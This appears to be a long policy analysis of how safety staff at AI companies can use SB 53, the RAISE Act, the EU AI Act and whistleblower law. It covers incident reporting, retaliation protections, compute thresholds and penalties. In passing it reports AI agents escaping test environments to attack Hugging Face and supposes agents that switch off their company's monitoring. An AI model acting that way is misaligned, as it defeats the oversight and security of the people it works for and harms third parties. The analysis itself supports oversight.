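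Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The article noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. An employee who wanted OpenAI to file a report would have had to argue that the incident was serious enough, without a clear threshold to cite.

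The AI Office has since started asking questions, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A company can report the number of incidents accurately only if someone has kept count. Safety staff at other companies could use this to persuade their employer to log every escape, including the harmless ones, before the Commission asks it the same question.

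### Attempts to widen the duty

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it described as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

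This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if no one was hurt. But it wouldn't cover an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring and never left the company's network, because that agent would not have bypassed a third party's controls. Many safety researchers would want to hear about that agent first, because later ones might be harder to stop.

The monitoring requirement could help staff more than the reporting requirement. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay to its research and needed meaningful amounts of computing power. If the law required monitoring during training, a safety team would have a much stronger claim to that computing power.

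Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. His worry has some basis in SB 53, which requires frameworks only from large frontier developers but incident reports from all frontier developers. A monitoring duty attached to the incident rules could therefore apply to smaller companies unless legislators exempted them.

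Senator Wiener, by contrast, said it had been a mistake to replace his vetoed bill, SB 1047, with a narrower law, Pho reported. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm hadn't happened yet. A company could still have disputed whether the Hugging Face attack increased that risk, but it would have had to examine the question and would probably have needed its safety staff to answer it.

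Newsom's executive order in September asked for advice on widening the definition of a reportable incident. That advice could have formed the basis of a special legislative session, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The November recommendations include expanded incident reporting and verified protocols for shutting models down. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state could use its proposed shutdown power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

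None of this is law yet, and Wiener won't be in the state senate to carry the bill because voters elected him to Congress in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Until the legislature acts, a company whose agents repeated the July attack would probably still have no duty to report it to California.

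## Legal protection for staff who raise concerns

Some employees may have a right to report a danger to California even when their company has no duty to do so, including before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 created this right in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full.

California's reporting rules didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. They also didn't cover similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). If an OpenAI evaluator had concluded in June that the model could escape its test environment and attack a hospital network, OpenAI would have had no incident to report. But the evaluator could have gone to the Attorney General, provided there was good reason to think the danger was large enough.

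### What section 1107.1 protects

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this but is protected even if mistaken.

The employee may go to:

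- the Attorney General, including through the state's whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists aren't on SB 53's list of people to whom staff can make protected disclosures. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The law therefore does little to protect a researcher who posts a warning online.

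The company also may not make a contract that prevents these disclosures. This rule responds to a real practice. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Under section 1107.1, a contract that stops a covered employee from warning the Attorney General is unlawful even if the company never enforces it. A promise not to criticise the company in public might be lawful if it made a clear exception for the protected disclosures.

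If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees.

The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A quick order could help an evaluator fired two weeks before a launch more than damages awarded three years later.

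Companies must tell covered employees about these rights. They can either display a notice at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. To send written notices, a company has to decide which employees are covered, and an engineer who has acknowledged one can later use it as evidence that they are covered.

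### Broken rules and lawful dangers

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53 and applies to every industry, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 preserved that protection and greatly expanded the violations employees can report, since a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework or misses a deadline for reporting a safety incident. Only covered employees have protection when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law.

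A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. A biosecurity evaluator qualifies, but a designer who works on the chatbot's menus doesn't.

A specific framework protects more people than a vague one. Suppose a company promised to test every new model for its ability to help with pathogens, and the designer learns that it skipped the latest model. The company has broken the law, so the designer can safely report it to the state. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, the designer's concern is about a danger that breaks no law, and the protection for reporting it is much weaker. Staff who draft precise commitments therefore also make it safer for colleagues in other departments to report when the company breaks them.

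SB 53's employee rules are broader than the rest of the law in one respect. The main part of the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The employee rules, which are in the Labor Code chapter, refer to foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. Legislators removed smaller foundation models from the bill in September 2025, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but kept the broader term in this chapter.

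The employer must still be a frontier developer, so it must have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the computing threshold. But a covered employee there could report a catastrophic risk from a small biology model that the company's framework doesn't have to cover. The wording may be an oversight, and a company might say so in court, but it would be arguing against the plain words of the statute.

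### A route to the board

Large frontier developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

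The quarterly rule probably gives staff more leverage inside the company than anything else in the section. A concern normally moves up one manager at a time, and any of them can soften it or decide not to pass it on. Under the rule, the company has to show the concern to the directors even if every manager in between thinks it is mistaken. The directors also see the response, so a manager who has answered "We're looking into it" three months in a row may prefer to fix the problem before the directors read that answer.

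The directors don't have to act on the disclosures they read. But if the danger later causes harm, they can't easily claim they weren't told, and some will ask questions for that reason alone. The company must share the disclosures themselves, so a slide with only "four concerns received, all closed" doesn't seem to be enough.

The internal channel is slow. A report made in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March, by which time a model planned for February would already be in public use. The general counsel or the Attorney General is a better choice for an urgent problem. The internal channel suits long-running problems, such as a monitoring system that has been broken since the autumn.

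Anonymous reporting may also fail to hide who made a report. If six people saw a failed test, a detailed report about it almost identifies its author. LawAI points out that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to find out who made a report. The law also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could have its own lawyers run it, and their duty is to the company. Staff could ask for an outside operator and a written promise that nobody will try to identify the people who use the channel.

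Staff could also ask the company to confirm that whoever reads the reports is a covered employee. When a danger breaks no law, section 1107.1 protects disclosures to a colleague only if that colleague is "another covered employee" with authority to investigate. Without that confirmation, a company could claim that a report to its legal department went to the wrong person. That would be an odd argument, since the law itself requires the reporting channel, but one sentence in the policy would rule it out.

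### Hard cases

California's law protects only employees, so it would not protect a contractor who lost their contract after telling the Attorney General that a model's biological safeguards fail. An earlier version of SB 53 included contractors, as another California State Assembly analysis shows, but legislators removed them. A contractor's best argument is that they are in practice an employee. LawAI thinks this could work for someone who has a long contract and works full-time for one company. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also warns developers that the state defines "employee" broadly.

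A freelancer who spends a week at each of five companies doesn't have the same protection as an employee. Staff of an outside evaluation organisation are in a similar position, because the developer isn't their employer. SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from ending their access to the model after a finding it dislikes.

An engineer outside the safety team has a better chance of being protected if they work on information security. The employee rules count a theft of model weights that results in property damage as a critical safety incident, and LawAI notes that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk. On a narrower reading, only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks would qualify. Until a court decides, the engineer can ask to have the wording of the law's definition of a protected employee written into their job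 description. A manager might agree to this fairly easily before a dispute, but is unlikely to once one has begun.

A danger that a researcher expects to kill 40 people may still be serious enough to report. The law's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a disaster that kills 40 will often seriously injure many more. LawAI criticises the law because a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to report, but that count leaves out the injured. The law also covers foreseeable and material risks, even if they are not the most likely outcome. A researcher whose best guess is 40 deaths may have good reason to think 200 is a real possibility, and should write that down.

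The definition excludes some serious dangers, such as deaths spread over many separate incidents. It also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, however large, because the law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

An employee who believes a concern in good faith may report it through the anonymous channel, but section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause. Suppose an evaluator hears at lunch that a model switched off its monitoring, believes it and reports it without checking. If the rumour is false and the company works out who sent the report, the evaluator may have no claim. Checking the logs first would put the evaluator in a much stronger position. The company could remove the problem by promising in its own policy not to punish anyone for an honest report.

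### What the critics get right

The harshest published criticism of SB 53's employee protections is partly mistaken. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the law protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, breaks the law, or threatens a catastrophe. Its table comparing SB 53 with other laws listed reports made before any harm as "not protected". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also treats the list of critical safety incidents as a condition for reporting.

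The statute uses that list to define which employees are covered. They may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a problem would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, which is much less than proof, but a nervous employee may not want to rely on that difference.

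Legislators sharply narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections in the first days of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that if too many people had these rights, more of them might use them unfairly, and that companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh trade secrets against disclosure but concludes that SB 53 doesn't go far enough.

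The trade-secret argument is weaker against a law that protects disclosures only to public authorities and people inside the company, because a contractor can tell the Attorney General about a failed safeguard without telling a competitor anything. The argument would be strong if the law protected leaks to the press.

Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes no difference, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority and California's runs the hotline that covered employees can use under the section. However, it is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, a question LawAI also raises. An employee who wants to brief a senator about a danger that breaks no law should talk to a lawyer first.

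The critics are mostly right about confidentiality. LawAI notes that California's *SB 53* doesn't require the state to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. The law does exempt covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and it bars the Attorney General from compromising the employees' confidentiality when publishing information about those reports. But neither rule stops an investigator from asking the company questions that reveal who complained.

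Luskin adds that the section doesn't specify back pay or compensation and still permits arbitration agreements. LawAI is more optimistic about compensation because it expects employees to have the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages. The arbitration problem is harder to answer, because a company that can move a dispute into a private hearing can keep the evidence, and often the safety problem itself, out of public view.

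### New York and the EU

New York's final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI points out that this law also covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold for harm, so significant harm to one person can be enough.

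The researcher who expects 40 deaths is therefore better protected in New York than in California. But New York's RAISE Act doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous channel, monthly updates or reports to directors. Illinois and Connecticut have followed California's approach to employee protection rather than New York's.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. California's law does not cover family members, and LawAI thinks this matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

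The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and must normally give feedback within three months. The directive doesn't require employers to pass reports to their directors, so California's rule is stronger on that point.

Since November 2025 the AI Office has run its own online channel, which accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but it is much less clear that European law would stop an American employer from firing that researcher, because the protection comes from the national laws that implement the directive.

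Like California's general law, the directive covers reports of lawbreaking but not reports of dangers that break no law. This gap matters less in Europe, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. Measure 8.3 of the Code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities about systemic risks. However, an employee couldn't rely on these examples in court as they could on a statute.

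### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of the three had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August.

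Grassley's bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, and the danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill also overrides agreements to arbitrate whistleblowers' claims and lets whistleblowers recover double back pay.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) details several weaknesses in the bill. An employee must show both that the danger exists and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so the company could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee isn't protected. The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law, so reporting that a company broke its SB 53 framework wouldn't by itself protect an employee. And it leaves out the staff of independent evaluation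 organisations, who may be the first to notice that a company has misreported their results.

Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill makes a silencing agreement unenforceable only after someone has spoken, which doesn't help a person still afraid of being sued. They want Congress to ban such agreements, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in finance. California already does much of this for covered employees.

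The table compares these laws on a danger that breaks no rule, which is the hardest kind to report safely.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Yes, above the catastrophic-risk threshold |
| California, general law | All employees | No |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific |
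| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others, including some relatives | Generally no |
| Grassley's bill | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

### Two dismissals

Nobody appears to have publicly sued under section 1107.1 since it took effect on 1 January 2026. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* describes the closest case, which Devin Kim filed against xAI in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. Kim alleges that a supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected proposed safety measures and then fired Kim just before a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

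xAI fired Kim in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the case rests on older California law. This shows in the complaint, which argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts. A covered employee today could say simply that the model was dangerous, if the danger was catastrophic. And if the company were a large frontier developer, firing the employee before the presentation wouldn't keep a report already in the anonymous channel from its directors.

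The other dismissal shows a limit of the law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The shifted burden of proof is meant for disputes like this one, where only the company knows why it acted. But harm to children from a chatbot would rarely count as a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

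Employees may also have used the new channels without anyone outside knowing. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about disclosures covered employees have made to the state. It won't include concerns raised only within a company.

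## Which companies are covered and what a violation costs them

Employees can use SB 53 only if their employer counts as a frontier developer, and most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers. Both terms depend on how many operations a company used to train its models, which companies rarely publish.

### One big model is enough

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model that takes more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases that model. If the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a large frontier developer.

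In January 2026 LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. xAI was probably large too, because it merged in 2025 with the social network X, whose advertising brings in far more than $500 million a year. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily passed the revenue test, but outsiders couldn't confirm that any of them had trained a large enough model. Anthropic had already published a framework for SB 53, so it was acting as if the law covered it.

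On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts later training.

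Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold for a frontier model and that several of its Opus models are below it. Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one Claude model is above the threshold. But most of the law's duties apply model by model, and many of the models its customers use every day may not be frontier models.

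### What staff can cite for a smaller model

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an evaluator thinks it gives real help with pathogens. SB 53 doesn't require the company to cover this model in its framework or publish a transparency report on it. If something goes wrong, the company is only "encouraged" to report the incident. The evaluator can still safely warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but only because the company has trained another model above the law's compute threshold.

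The evaluator should first add up the training compute, because an update can push a model over the 10^26 threshold. Suppose the original training run took 6 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning added 2 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25 at release. If the company later trains the same model for another 3 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model, although the original wasn't. A company that releases several updates a year could cross the threshold without anyone on the safety team noticing. Staff can ask who keeps the running total and request a forecast before each new round of training.

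Safety staff can also try to get around the threshold by persuading the company to write a framework that covers every flagship model, or every model that reaches a certain score on a hacking test. SB 53 doesn't prevent a framework from covering more than the law requires, and the state could then try to enforce the broader promise. The company could argue that the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a promise about a smaller model isn't part of the legally binding framework. No court has settled this. The broader promise would still be useful, because the company would have to explain publicly why it was withdrawing it.

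The threshold is also likely to cover fewer dangerous models over time. Nesov estimated that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, newer training methods could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. Operations are also a rough guide to ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

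California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on capabilities would make it hard for companies to tell in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. New York may be able to move faster, since its new oversight office's tasks include updating the definitions, according to KPMG (2026). Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

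### Europe's lower threshold, and the companies that signed the Code

CSIS found that frontier AI rules differ more in whom they cover than in what they require. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is well above that threshold, so its developer must complete the full risk assessment before selling it in the EU.

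The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't have that risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or reach. More efficient training can therefore take a dangerous model outside SB 53 without taking it outside Article 55. An employee at a company that sells in Europe will often have a better case under EU law, even if they work in San Francisco and the model's first customers are American.

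How detailed that case can be depends on whether the employer signed the Code. The companies that signed in full include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and the French developer Mistral. No major Chinese developer was among the initial signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't lower the maximum fine, and it may raise the actual fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets the amount. The Commission has also said it may send more requests for information to companies that haven't signed, since it will know less about how they comply.

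Staff at Meta have less specific requirements to cite. An evaluator at Google can point to the Code's requirement for adequate computing power, while an evaluator at Meta has to start from the duty to "assess and mitigate" and ask the legal department what the company does instead of following the Code. That is a reasonable question, and Meta needs an answer anyway in case the AI Office asks.

### Penalties and the authorities that impose them

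| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who seeks or imposes the penalty | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

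A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European penalty for the same company would be $600 million.

California's cap applies to each violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company leaves the same risk assessment out of three transparency reports, that looks like three violations. If it leaves a misleading sentence on its website for 90 days, the state could try to claim 90 violations, but the law doesn't provide for daily penalties and a judge might well count only one. The penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, so a first offence could cost far less than $1 million.

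SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. California might be able to enforce those duties against smaller developers through its general law against unfair business practices, since SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. That law allows courts to order a company to stop unlawful conduct. SB 53's own penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so the Attorney General can't use it to halt a release.

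LawAI doubts that the state is well placed to act on what it learns. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when something is dangerous but legal. LawAI also argues that both need more technical expertise, without which they may struggle to tell whether a well-written report is also a good one.

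The European Commission has stronger powers. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a company for refusing to comply with any of these or for breaching the Act's duties. The same maximum fine applies if a company negligently gives an incorrect or incomplete answer to a formal request for information. Guessing at an answer could therefore lead to as large a fine as the original breach, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to ask the staff who know the answer.

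LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that Article 78(5) lets European regulators share what they learn with American regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement. A company therefore can't safely assume that American regulators won't find out what it admits to European ones.

### The enforcement record so far

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both sets of penalties are less than a year old, and the European ones are four months old.

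California acted against OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face, although there had been an earlier complaint about OpenAI's framework. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. His office subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) added that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

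The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

Liability for public nuisance can far exceed SB 53's $1 million cap. This much older doctrine covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares. In 2014 a California court relied on it to order three companies to pay $1.15 billion to clean up lead paint. After appeals, the companies settled for $305 million.

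In Europe, the main known action since August is the AI Office's questioning of OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. A fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If AI cases take as long, an executive who ignores Article 55 today may have changed jobs by the time the company is fined.

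### When complying is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will comply when

p × F + R > C.

Here p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. R is the expected cost of a violation's other consequences, such as bad publicity, lawsuits and lost contracts, weighted by their likelihood. C is the cost of complying. The company's leaders estimate all of these values, so a serious legal risk gives staff little leverage if the leaders underestimate it.

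An imaginary company with $20 billion in revenue promised 20 days of testing but wants to launch after five. All the figures in this example are invented. Waiting three more weeks would cost $27 million in delayed sales and $3 million in staff and computing power, for a total cost (C) of $30 million. Launching early would break three rules in California, with a combined maximum penalty of $3 million. In Europe the fine could be up to $600 million, and the table also includes a smaller fine of $100 million. The example assumes a 10% chance of a penalty in every case.

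| | California | EU, modest fine | EU, maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | $3 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| p × F | $0.3 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| C | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| R needed to make compliance cheaper | Over $29.7 million | Over $20 million | None |

California's fine would do little to deter an early launch here, because even if the company were certain to pay the full $3 million, it would still save $27 million before counting other costs. The European maximum would justify the delay if the chance of paying it were above 5%, but a first fine is unlikely to be the maximum.

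The expected penalty can exceed the cost of complying when staff ask for something cheap. Suppose the company forgot to include a summary of its loss-of-control assessment in a transparency report, and two people could write it in a week for $20,000. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty is worth $100,000, five times the cost of the work. SB 53's penalty is large enough to persuade a company to write a missing document, but much too small to make it delay a profitable launch. Staff who want something expensive will do better if they can split it into smaller requests, such as a week of extra testing on the result that worries them most.

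Staff can also change p, the chance of a penalty. If a dated memo raises p from 10% to 40%, the expected fine in California is still only $1.2 million. With the modest European fine, the expected fine rises from $10 million to $40 million, and $40 million is more than the cost of waiting. The same memo therefore gives staff much more leverage at a company that also has to answer to the AI Office.

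The condition describes the hardest case, a company that treats the fine as a business expense. Many executives obey laws without working out the odds, and a general counsel who knowingly helps a company break one risks their career.

### Does bad publicity matter more than the fine?

In California, R, the expected cost of a violation apart from the fine, almost has to be much larger than the fine for a violation to cost more than waiting. Suppose the imaginary company's largest customers could cancel $500 million in contracts if it broke a safety law, and its leaders think there is a 5% chance that they would. The expected loss is $25 million, and another $5 million for lawyers and a damaged reputation brings R to $30 million. Adding the expected fine of $0.3 million, about 1% of the total, brings the cost of a violation to $30.3 million, slightly more than the cost of waiting.

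The events of 2026 support this up to a point. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI added costly safeguards and, as Constantin reported, asked for a stricter law. The state told Pho that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so something other than an SB 53 fine must have prompted the company to act. It may have been embarrassment, fear of lawsuits, the prospect of a harsher law, or its leaders' alarm at what the models had done.

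But in the disputes over paperwork, bad press about OpenAI's framework in February evidently didn't make the company careful enough to avoid the new accusations that Forlini reported in September. Newspapers and customers react strongly when a model attacks someone, but much less when a long document omits a risk rating. Safety staff mostly need leverage before anyone has been hurt.

Another problem with relying on R is that much of it would exist without any safety law. A company whose agents hack a hospital will be in the news anyway. The law adds leverage only insofar as it makes the costs in R larger or more likely. It can do this by giving journalists a published promise to compare with what happened, or by giving a customer's lawyers a violation to cite when they want to end a contract. If the company's promise was vague, the law adds very little to R.

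In Europe the fine could matter more than the publicity, because the maximum is a percentage of turnover and grows with the company. If the imaginary company doubled its revenue to $40 billion, the European maximum would rise to $1.2 billion, while California's would stay at $1 million per violation. The power to withdraw a model from the market may worry leaders even more, since losing three months of European sales of a flagship model could easily cost a company of that size more than a moderate fine.

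### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could remove the American part of this calculation. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and the California Legislature wrote into SB 53 that the act doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

Congress has come close to preempting state AI laws more than once. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. A bill from Representative Michael Baumgartner would suspend many state AI laws for five years.

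President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state ones. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress preempts it or a court strikes it down.

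Congress appears to have passed no preemption law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, though members can reintroduce them. In November the Governor of California was still criticizing the federal government for leaving AI regulation to the companies.

A federal law wouldn't necessarily abolish the duties that help staff. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Congress might keep requiring published frameworks and incident reports but move enforcement to a federal agency. Or it might keep the reports but drop the employee protections, which would be much worse for safety staff.

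The law deters company leaders less now if they think Congress may later block it. A suit over a violation this month might take two years to finish. If leaders think there is an even chance that Congress will block the law before then, and that this would end the case, they will halve the expected fine, from $300,000 to $150,000 in the example. Whether preemption would end a pending case depends on how Congress words the federal law, but leaders who want to launch may assume that it would.

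The effect is larger for work that takes years to produce results. A manager who expects SB 53 to stop applying may still approve a transparency report that is due next month. But that manager has less reason to hire four permanent evaluators or spend a year building a better monitoring system, and may offer a three-month contractor instead.

If leaders instead expect California to adopt the stricter standards recommended in November soon, building the monitoring system early could save money. Congress also can't repeal the EU's AI Act, though American officials have pressed the EU to soften its digital rules. So at a company that sells in Europe, staff can protect a long-term request from the risk of federal preemption by tying it to Article 55 and the Code as well as to SB 53.

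## How compliance turns into paperwork, and when it does not

A company whose leaders take the law seriously may comply with it and still end up no safer. A regulator can spot a missing report much more easily than a hurried test, so the simplest way to stay out of trouble is often to produce the report and change nothing else.

### What counts as paper compliance

Paper compliance means producing the documents a law requires without changing the decisions they describe. It can happen even when every document is accurate and on time. Suppose a company promises in its framework to assess biological risk before each release. The head of product has already given customers a launch date, and nobody at the company can name a test result that would change it. The evaluators run their tests, someone writes up the results, and the model launches on the promised date.

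Minimal compliance can look much the same from outside. A company might run only the tests it promised and spend as little as possible on them, but still hold back a model that fails them. Its safety staff may find this frustrating, but their tests do affect whether a model is launched.

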